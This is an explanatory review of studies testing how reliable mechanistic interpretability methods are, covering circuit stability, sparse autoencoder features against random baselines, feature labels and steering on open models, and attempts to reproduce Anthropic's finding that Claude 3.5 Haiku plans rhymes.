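Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the noise at each stage. In GPT-2 small, which is small enough to patch exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its average effect. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Some of the instability therefore comes from the model's own behaviour, and the approximation adds more.

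They next ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks. For one test, they made 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

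| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean disagreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The last column gives the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. An index of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. The rest differ even though the runs used the same model, method and pool of prompts, and a reader who saw only one of the circuits could not tell which edges might change. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is at least 0.8, which corresponds to about 89% shared edges.

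The relatively small effect of paraphrasing may not extend to other tools. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) found that replacing one word with a synonym could change many of the most active SAE and transcoder features in five families of open models.

Changing the software's settings had a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations on the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Two of them produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges with a Jaccard index of 0.086, or three shared edges. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts, so the disagreement rate gives no reason to prefer either one.

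On IOI, the circuits from two configurations shared only one edge. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the circuits had only six and nine edges and were poor explanations of the model. Each gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so it isn't surprising that they differed. The study also provides little direct evidence about the 26 heads that the original team found in GPT-2 small by a slower method and supported with further experiments.

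Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their index treats every edge as equally important, so it could miss a stable core when minor edges vary between runs. The model reuses all the IOI heads on altered sentences, which suggests that such a core can exist. To find out, researchers would have to publish the variation between runs along with the circuit, which the team says researchers seldom do.

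### Several perfect explanations of one network

More prompts would reduce sampling noise but would not help if several explanations fit the model equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. The unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, since noise alone can also make results change.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, had earlier looked for the problem in networks small enough for them to test every possible circuit. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately for each case where the inputs differ. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and asked which method it uses and where in the network.

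They first ran every subset of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons with logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations, and found 45,543 labellings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

The team also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for the neurons that carry it out. They tested candidates by copying activations between inputs and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search uses the same kind of test. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total, so an experimenter who had tried just one would have found perfect evidence for it.

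The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of interpretations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, probably because it left less of the network unused.

Some of these counts overstate the disagreement. The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so two perfect circuits may differ only by a harmless edge. The team also ran each circuit by deleting everything else, which is equivalent to zero ablation. As in the X-Proportion model, a different ablation can change which edges are necessary. Neither point accounts for the two different algorithms that both passed every intervention.

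Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network. Any explanation that reliably predicts or controls the network is enough for someone who wants only to do that. Finding out which algorithm the network runs requires evidence that can separate the candidates, and choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one answer in their experiments. They recommend checking an explanation against several different criteria. The IOI circuit already has some of this support, since the copying tests and attention patterns are separate from its faithfulness score.

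Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so the extent of the problem in such models is unknown. The team tested one larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that the networks they studied are very different from language models trained on large and varied datasets, but argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear at that scale should show why.

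## Testing learned features against random and simple baselines

The IOI circuit is made of attention heads, which are parts that the model's designers chose. A head or neuron may not correspond to a single concept, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few directions at a time. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to recover those directions.

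### Training a sparse autoencoder

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, multiplies an activation *x* by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function such as ReLU that sets many of the results to zero:

$$z = f(W^{enc}x + b^{enc})$$

The vector *z* is the sparse code, and each entry gives the strength of one feature. The second half, the decoder, has a fixed direction *d_j* for each feature and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

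$$\hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b^{dec}$$

The SAE has many more features than the activation has dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\right]$$

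The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by λ. Suppose an activation is (3, 4). An SAE could rebuild it from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with strengths 3 and 4, which adds 7λ to the loss. A single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) could rebuild it with strength 5, which adds only 5λ. If this combination is common in the data, giving it its own feature can lower the loss. Some newer designs, such as TopK, drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

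Neither term measures whether a feature means anything to a person or whether the model uses it. A language model later reads passages where the feature is active and writes a short label for it. A model then uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in other text, and the accuracy of those predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

The best-known claims for this method come from Anthropic's 2024 paper *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Its researchers trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model, and reported features that people could interpret, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They also reported that they could steer the model with these features. When they turned up a feature for transit infrastructure, Claude's advice on getting to a nearby grocery store changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

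To retry this on an open model, outsiders need SAEs for that model. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on one data-centre graphics card. That is practical for one layer, but the time adds up over dozens of layers and several sizes of SAE. Outsiders can avoid this training by using public collections such as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and can get the labels from Neuronpedia.

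### The coffee feature on Llama 3.1 8B

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used these resources to try to reproduce Anthropic's main results on Llama 3.1 8B. They used the Llama Scope SAEs for all 32 layers, each with 32,768 features, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Their comparison assumes, as Anthropic's researchers do, that different models learn similar features.

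The basic results reproduced. The main example was a feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". In a paragraph about a café, it was active on "coffee" and "espresso" but not on "portafilter" or "crema". It was also active on coffee terms in German and Japanese translations. Ronge and colleagues then wrote sentences for four levels of relevance that Anthropic had used, from unrelated to clearly about the topic, and the feature's activation rose with each level.

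Steering worked too. Llama normally continued "My favorite drink is" with "a margarita", but with "coffee" when the feature was turned up. With the feature turned down, Llama no longer named coffee as the part of a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil. Three more abstract features, for sadness, hypothetical phrasing and lists, also behaved as expected from their labels. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect.

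But other features did not match their labels:

| Label | When the feature was active |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" (layer 29) | On the letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | Also on "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | On "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone |
| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | On 96.67% of all tokens |

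Steering confirmed the first mismatch. When the researchers turned the layer-29 feature down, the model stopped using "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral and wrote words such as "casket" instead. The feature affected a string of letters, but its label named only one word containing that string.

Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between similar features. Over 150 features across the 32 layers have labels that mention coffee, including five in layer 18. For each of these five, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit its label, such as "Urban roast bar" for the one about café culture. If the labels were accurate, each list should have activated its own feature most strongly. According to the published totals, two of the five lists did, compared with about one expected by chance. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded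 to different words and steered the model differently.

Steering strength caused further problems. Without steering, Llama named baseball as its favourite sport. A tennis feature changed this to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced "coffee" at strength 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6, and the grammar began to break down at 8. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin at every strength tested.

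These steering failures are weaker evidence than the wrong labels because they depend on sampled text, whereas reading a feature's activation involves no sampling. Ronge and colleagues fixed the random seed and showed one 70-token continuation for each setting, so the switch from baseball to soccer may reflect a small change in probabilities that would not have changed the topic under another seed.

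They also acknowledge that their examples are not representative, so the examples can't show how often labels fail. They argue that a tool for safety-critical use has to be reliable, so even a few easily found failures are concerning. The failure rate in Claude could be higher or lower. Anthropic's largest SAE had about 34 million features, roughly a thousand times as many as each SAE tested here, and larger SAEs tend to split broad features into narrower ones.

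Both of Anthropic's basic claims held on a different model, but only for some features. Readers can't tell which ones from the labels, a limitation Anthropic's researchers partly acknowledged when they wrote that automated labels are only hypotheses. Ronge and colleagues also point to a footnote in Anthropic's paper, which reports that a feature's activation predicts its effect on the output much less accurately than a gradient-based estimate does. Since the labels are based on activations, Ronge and colleagues recommend judging features by their effect on the output.

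### Features in a model that has learned nothing

Testing an SAE on a model with random weights provides a control. Such a model has learned nothing, so if SAEs score high on both random and trained models, those scores can't be evidence of learned concepts.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its published checkpoint from before training and with two copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these copies kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. As a further control, they gave the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time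 it appeared.

They trained SAEs on all these versions, sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write the labels. They then gave the same model passages with some tokens marked and had it classify whether the marks fitted the label. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low. This agrees with a 2023 Anthropic result, in which interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

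A random network can score well because it still treats each word consistently. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sparse combination of directions, *x* = *Dz* + ε, where *D* holds the directions, *z* is mostly zeros and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse code *z* is the same, so an SAE may still recover it. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation. They also found signs in toy experiments that random networks with nonlinearities can make their inputs look even sparser. They did not settle which effect matters more.

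The features from random models were mostly simple. In the examples that Heap and colleagues published, one was active on "small", another on "tasks", and a third on "Stark", whether in Tony Stark or Starkville. A label for such a feature is easy to write and easy to test. To measure this simplicity, the researchers calculated how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

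Here *p_t* is the share of the feature's total activation that occurs on token *t*. The value is zero if the feature responds to a single token and grows as it responds to more. The value rose from layer to layer in trained models, while features in random models continued to respond to only a few tokens. Trained models also had features that responded to many tokens and still matched their labels well.

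SAEs therefore find something in trained models that is absent from random ones, but the standard interpretability score can fail to detect it. Heap and colleagues claim no more than this. Other papers cite their work under an earlier title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title describes a failure of the metrics, which is closer to what they found.

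The result may also depend on the data. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that SAEs extracted considerably more structure from trained chess transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because many concepts correspond to rare words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. Researchers can also check chess features against the known board, so they don't have to rely on labels.

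### Random features in a trained model

Korznikov and colleagues ran the reverse control, keeping the language model intact and randomising parts of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

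They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four measures. The first two were reconstruction, measured by the share of variance explained, and the interpretability score. The third was a probing test, which used the single best feature to classify texts by properties such as sentiment or topic. The fourth was an editing test, which tried to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, by changing features, without affecting other facts.

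Their summary reports that the baselines matched trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline did so well on everything. The results for one common SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show the difference:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
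| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The random decoder had the best probing score of the three baselines but the worst editing score. Across all models and layers tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three training runs per version. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines "match" the trained SAEs overall.

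The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. The probing test uses the encoder's output, and the version with a random decoder still has a trained encoder. The random encoder is therefore the fairer control for that test. It scored 0.638, and guessing would score 0.50, so its advantage over chance was about 62% of the trained SAE's.

The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than a cosine of 0.8 may suggest. Let *r* be the random starting direction and *u* any perpendicular direction, both of length 1. The rule allows

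$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. If training must keep a direction's cosine with its random start at 0.8 or above, it can still turn that direction toward the feature until their cosine is about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is close to zero, but that only rules out a close match. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.31 with the feature, the editing score fell to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637.

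Still, even the fully random parts scored far higher than they would if the tests measured only learned concepts. One reason is that among 73,728 random features, some will line up with almost any topic, and the probing test picks the best. The editing test has a different problem in layer 19, where it barely separates trained from random because all versions scored between 0.49 and 0.52.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, but one of those three, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK found 43% and the other designs found 7 to 9%. TopK's advantage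 did not hold on Gemma, where the partly random versions again came close to the trained one. The results count against treating good reconstruction as proof of correct features. The team presents them this way, and calls its work a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs.

### The dead salmon and the missing control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats these placebo results as part of a wider statistical problem. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The researchers had run many tests without correcting for their number. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of pure noise produce about 50 apparent findings.

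The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model from Google, after randomising all its weights. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove those correlations. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, a result that is harder to dismiss. The activations of a randomised network still carry information about which words a sentence contains, so the probe may be accurate even though the network has not learned what a positive review is.

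As a remedy, the paper proposes comparing every finding with the result of the same method on a suitable random network. Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained model with 80% accuracy, 30 points better than guessing. If randomised copies of the model average 75%, training accounts for only 5 of those points. According to the paper, a formal version of this test removed some false discoveries from probing and substantially shrank other effects. Li and colleagues had used a simple control of this kind, running their Othello probes on an untrained network.

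The right control depends on the claim. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters at all. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether that block matters, and a partly trained snapshot can show whether the finding depends on the later stages of training. Neuroscientists can't randomise a brain, but researchers can easily make all of these controls from an open-weight model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this comparison "a low bar", because an explanation can beat a random network and still be one of many that fit equally well, as in the small XOR network. The paper therefore also recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and declare in advance which questions it should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. For the coffee feature, the question might be what Llama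 writes when someone turns the feature up, the explanation would be the feature's one-line label, and the error would be how often the label predicts the wrong topic. Ronge and colleagues collected individual errors of this kind but did not calculate an error rate.

### SAE features against ordinary classifiers

A feature could beat a random baseline and still be no more useful than an older, simpler method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this by training probes to read properties of a text. They expected SAEs to help when training data were scarce or unreliable, because a probe that starts from a few meaningful features should have less to learn.

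They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Most of the tests used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with the public Gemma Scope SAEs. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to the activations.

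The researchers measured how much someone would gain by adding SAE probes to a set of other methods. For each task, this person would pick whichever method did best on validation data and then use it on new data. This avoided favouring SAEs unfairly, as trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score would have done. With plenty of balanced data, the person would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data would have fallen slightly.

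SAE probes did not help in the harder conditions either. The researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, but adding SAE probes brought no meaningful gain at any setting. They also compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression after flipping up to half of the training labels, and the SAE probe did no better. On eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 where guessing scores 0.5, but it scored only 0.64 on French translations. The coffee feature had worked in three languages, so each feature has to be checked separately before it is called multilingual.

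Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to find out why their own results differed. Anthropic had used a single dataset that was not available to them. It had also taken each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while they had used only the values at the last token. When they switched to the highest values on a subset of their tasks, SAE probes won far more often, until they gave the baselines access to the whole text too.

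| SAE probe reads | Baseline reads | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Strongest value in the text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Last token or a learned weighting of all tokens | 8.7% |

Anthropic's baseline had also used the whole text, but it took the strongest value of each activation entry. This works badly because a single entry usually has no meaning of its own. The reported advantage may therefore have come from a weak baseline. An unusual dataset could also explain it, and nobody can tell which without the data.

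SAEs did help the researchers find problems in two datasets. One feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels of CoLA, an established grammar dataset. A panel of three language models later judged 25% of a sample of those labels to be wrong. Another feature revealed that, in a dataset for telling human from machine writing, the machine texts were more likely to end in a full stop. Logistic regression could also reveal both problems, but the researchers noticed them first through the SAE. On the mislabelled grammar examples, the single feature was considerably more accurate than the baseline.

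Two of the five researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had helped build Gemma Scope, so some of this criticism came from people with a stake in the tools. In March 2025, their interpretability team at Google DeepMind also published negative results on practical tasks as it gave SAE research a lower priority.

### Steering, and the case for SAEs

Steering with learned features also has simple alternatives. Someone who wants a model to talk about coffee can ask it to, or can take the average difference between its activations on texts about coffee and on other texts, and add that to its activations as it runs. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, reported that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. Its authors include Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts, who had also defended distributed alignment search against the criticism that its results could be illusory.

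In May 2026, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines* replied with the opposite claim. It uses AxBench's ratings on two layers of Gemma-2-9b-it, a version of the model tuned to follow instructions, with topics drawn from several Stack Exchange forums. All the generated texts are public, and the published examples were picked at random, which partly answers the worry about selected demonstrations. However, the researchers chose the steering strengths for those examples to make the effect visible. A user would also have to choose a strength, and Ronge and colleagues found that the right one varied between features. The reply weakens any general claim that SAEs lose at steering, but it covers only one model.

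Newer SAE designs have brought less progress in probing. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight kinds of SAE published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. A 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related data when the probes used whole texts and all the features at once. But the baselines read only a single token, the same imbalance that had raised the win rate to 19.6%.

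These comparisons cover tasks where the researcher already knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it. SAEs may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with the grammar dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues list a few earlier successes of this kind, including one that used SAE features to find and remove bias in a classifier and one that found misaligned features in a model trained to predict human preferences. Each study examined a single case, and the baselines varied in quality.

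The tests also leave open how well learned features work for building circuits. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders or claim that their results extend to them, so transcoders, including cross-layer ones, need their own random controls.

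## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, retried on small open models

Transcoders also supplied the evidence for the well-known claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic made the claim in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Anthropic keeps both the model and the transcoder private, so all the rechecks use open models.

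### How the planned word came to light

Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Leaving out constant terms, the predicted output of layer *l* is

$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} W^{k \to l} z^{k}$$

where *z^k* holds the strengths of the features that read from layer *k*. The one for Claude had 30 million features across all layers.

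For a single prompt, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the MLP neurons with these features, fixed the attention patterns at their original values and added an error term for what the features did not reproduce. Each feature's direct effect on later features then becomes a simple product, and software can trace an output word back to the features that led to it. The resulting attribution graph describes the replacement model rather than Claude itself, so the researchers checked it by steering the real model.

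In the researchers' main example, Claude had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, "rabbit" traced back to the line break, where features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before Claude wrote any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

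They then turned the "rabbit" and "habit" features down and a "green" feature up, one token at a time. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line, which became "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. That figure may include near misses, since one of the successes they display for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

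Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the transcoder missed some features or Claude does not always plan. The researchers present their examples as proof that a mechanism exists in particular cases, but say they can't guarantee that it operates more widely.

### Seven setups on a consumer graphics card

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, split the claim into three parts: steering works at a single position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line. The first part alone is compatible with improvisation, because steering just before the rhyme could push the model towards a different next word.

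Jacopin used four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six public cross-layer transcoders, on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory. A typical prompt has three complete lines, the third ending in "about", and a fourth that breaks off after "And found a hidden passage". He turned down features that promote words rhyming with "about", turned up one that promotes "around", and measured the probability that "around" would come next. He repeated this at every token and at eight strengths, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme.

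| Setup | Probability of the injected word before steering | Highest probability with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000001 | 0.853 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.00000005 | 0.482 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, smaller transcoder | 0.0000003 | 0.009 |
| Four other Qwen3 setups | at most 0.0000003 | at most 0.000005 |

Steering had its effect at a single position in each of the seven setups. This was the last token of the prompt in six setups and the token before it in the seventh. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 older pairings of a prompt with an injected feature. The effect was detectable in 247 of them, and it always peaked at the last token. So the first part of the claim held, but at a position where the model has nothing left to plan. Only the Llama and Gemma setups reached probabilities high enough to change the text.

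A reviewer of an earlier version pointed out that the last token would stand out anyway, because a feature that promotes a word can raise that word's score directly there, whereas at an earlier position its effect must first pass through attention. Jacopin tested this with random features, a control in the spirit of the dead-salmon argument. For each one, he measured whether steering with it made the word it promotes more likely. The effect peaked at the last token for 10 of 10 random features in Gemma, 9 of 10 in Llama and 6 of 10 in Qwen.

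The location of the peak is therefore partly a result of steering in general, and its height is better evidence of whether the effect is specific to the chosen feature. No random feature raised its own word above a probability of 0.003, while the chosen features reached 0.482 in Gemma and 0.853 in Llama. In the Qwen setup, the chosen feature did only four times better than the best random one, which Jacopin does not count as a specific effect.

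The control does not explain away the result on Claude, where the effective position was several words before the rhyme. But Lindsey and colleagues do not report a similar test with random features at the line break. Such a test would show how much of the 70% is specific to features for planned words.

### Nothing for the rhyme at the line break

In the small models, steering at any of the prompt's three line breaks left the injected word's probability essentially unchanged. But these prompts stop just before the rhyme, so Jacopin also cut them off after the third line, steered at that line break, and let the model write the whole fourth line. He sampled 8,640 lines this way.

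The steering clearly had an effect, but mainly on the start of the line instead of the rhyme at the end. In the main Gemma setup, "around" became the first word of 703 out of 720 lines, compared with none without steering. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which opens with the injected word but still ends with the original rhyme. The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38. When Jacopin excluded lines that ended in "around" itself, the rise was from 17 to 23, which could easily be due to chance.

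He also excluded every line containing "around", which left 17 rhymes without steering and none with it. He concludes that steering removes rhymes the model would have produced by itself, but the comparison can't support that, because only 17 of the steered lines lack the word. At the unsteered rate, fewer than one of those lines would have had the injected rhyme. The safer conclusion is that steering at the line break made no detectable difference to the rhyme. The samples were large enough to rule out a share of redirected lines anywhere near 70%. The smallest detectable share was under 2% in two of the four setups and 5 to 6% in the other two.

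To look for a plan directly, Jacopin examined every feature active at the line breaks and counted those that promote the upcoming rhyme. These features were no more common there than in the middle of a line. In Gemma, they made up 0% of active features at line breaks and 0.28% elsewhere. In Llama, they made up 1.02% and 2.06%. The test covered one prompt per setup and would miss a plan held in features that do not directly promote rhyming words.

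Activation patching avoids that problem because it needs no features. Jacopin wrote pairs of prompts for Gemma 2 2B that differed only in the last word of the third line. He copied the whole residual stream at the line break from one prompt to the other, at every layer, and had the model write the fourth line. The new line matched the other prompt's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases (less than 1%), compared with 4 without patching. Gemma rhymed correctly in only 28% of these lines to begin with, so even a perfect transfer could not have changed them all. The activations at the line break did differ between the two prompts, so they carried information about the last word of the line, but Gemma did not use it for the rhyme.

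### Why Jacopin does not call it a refutation

Jacopin calls his result a boundary condition, meaning a limit on where the finding applies, and says it is not evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. His experiment differs from the original in several ways that could each produce a null result.

| | Lindsey and colleagues | Jacopin |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 100 to 1,000 times larger by Jacopin's estimate | 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters |
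| Transcoder | 30 million features | 426,000 to 2.5 million features, or 16,000 to 20,000 per layer |
| Finding features | Trace back from a word that the model wrote | Search for features that directly promote a word |
| Steering strength | No value given | Eight values; the best ranged from 1 to 25 |

The way Jacopin found the features may matter most. Searching for features that promote "around" favours ones that make the model write it immediately, and his did so at the line break. Tracing back from a finished rhyme can find a feature that represents the word without promoting it as the next token. Jacopin says no software can draw the graphs needed for this tracing with these transcoders on consumer hardware. The features he turned down were also inactive at the positions where steering worked, so unlike Lindsey and colleagues, he never suppressed an active plan.

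Small choices had large effects. In one Qwen setup, injecting a different feature raised the best result from 3.5 to 33,860 times the starting probability. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the models improvise. After reviewers objected, Jacopin reran the experiment on a larger scale and now says only that he did not recover the line-break plan.

### Open models that read the rhyme from the last word

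Patching the line break has a limitation even without a transcoder. The last word of the previous line is still in the prompt, and the model can attend to that word while generating the next line. If the model gets the rhyme from there, intervening at the line break won't change the rhyme.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) patched both positions in 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fright", replaced its activations at one position with those from a line ending in "fear", and counted how often the next line rhymed with "fear". The table shows some of their results for patches at all layers.

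| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B used the line break to carry rhyme information. Around layer 30 of 62, five attention heads copy this information from the last word to the line break, after which patching the last word alone no longer works. The percentages are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3 27B and the other models is far too large for that to matter.

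The results make Jacopin's null result less informative. The inactive line break he found in Llama and Gemma is what one would expect from most open models, including some that are thirty times larger. His Qwen results are even weaker evidence against rhyme planning, because the two smallest Qwen models barely rhyme, and patching the last word hardly redirected the rhyme in them either.

Ma and Rui also trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, the probes did well even though patching those activations had no effect. A model can carry information at a position without using it, as with Makelov and colleagues' disconnected directions.

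### How much planning the open models do

Evidence of planning has to come from the words between the two rhyming words, which should lead up to the second. A change in the last word does not prove planning. If an experimenter makes the model treat "fright" as "fear", the next line will end with a different rhyme even if the model improvises, because it looks up the earlier word when it chooses the last one.

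Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for rhyme planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used no transcoders and steered the models with average differences in activations, for example between lines that rhyme with "pain" and lines that rhyme with "sick". Steering at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme in all the models. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

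To test the words in between, they took a finished second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed its last word and the line before it, and asked the model to complete what was left. If the line had been leading up to its rhyme, the model should often choose a word with the same sound as the one removed. Every model did this more often than chance, and steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the old one. In one example, steering changed the end of a line from "every trick" to "sun and rain", so the change began before the final word.

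This is the best evidence for planning in small open models, but it concerns groups of rhyming words, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had claimed that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a specific word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer towards a specific word, "night" or "light", at the line break. On a single test prompt, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

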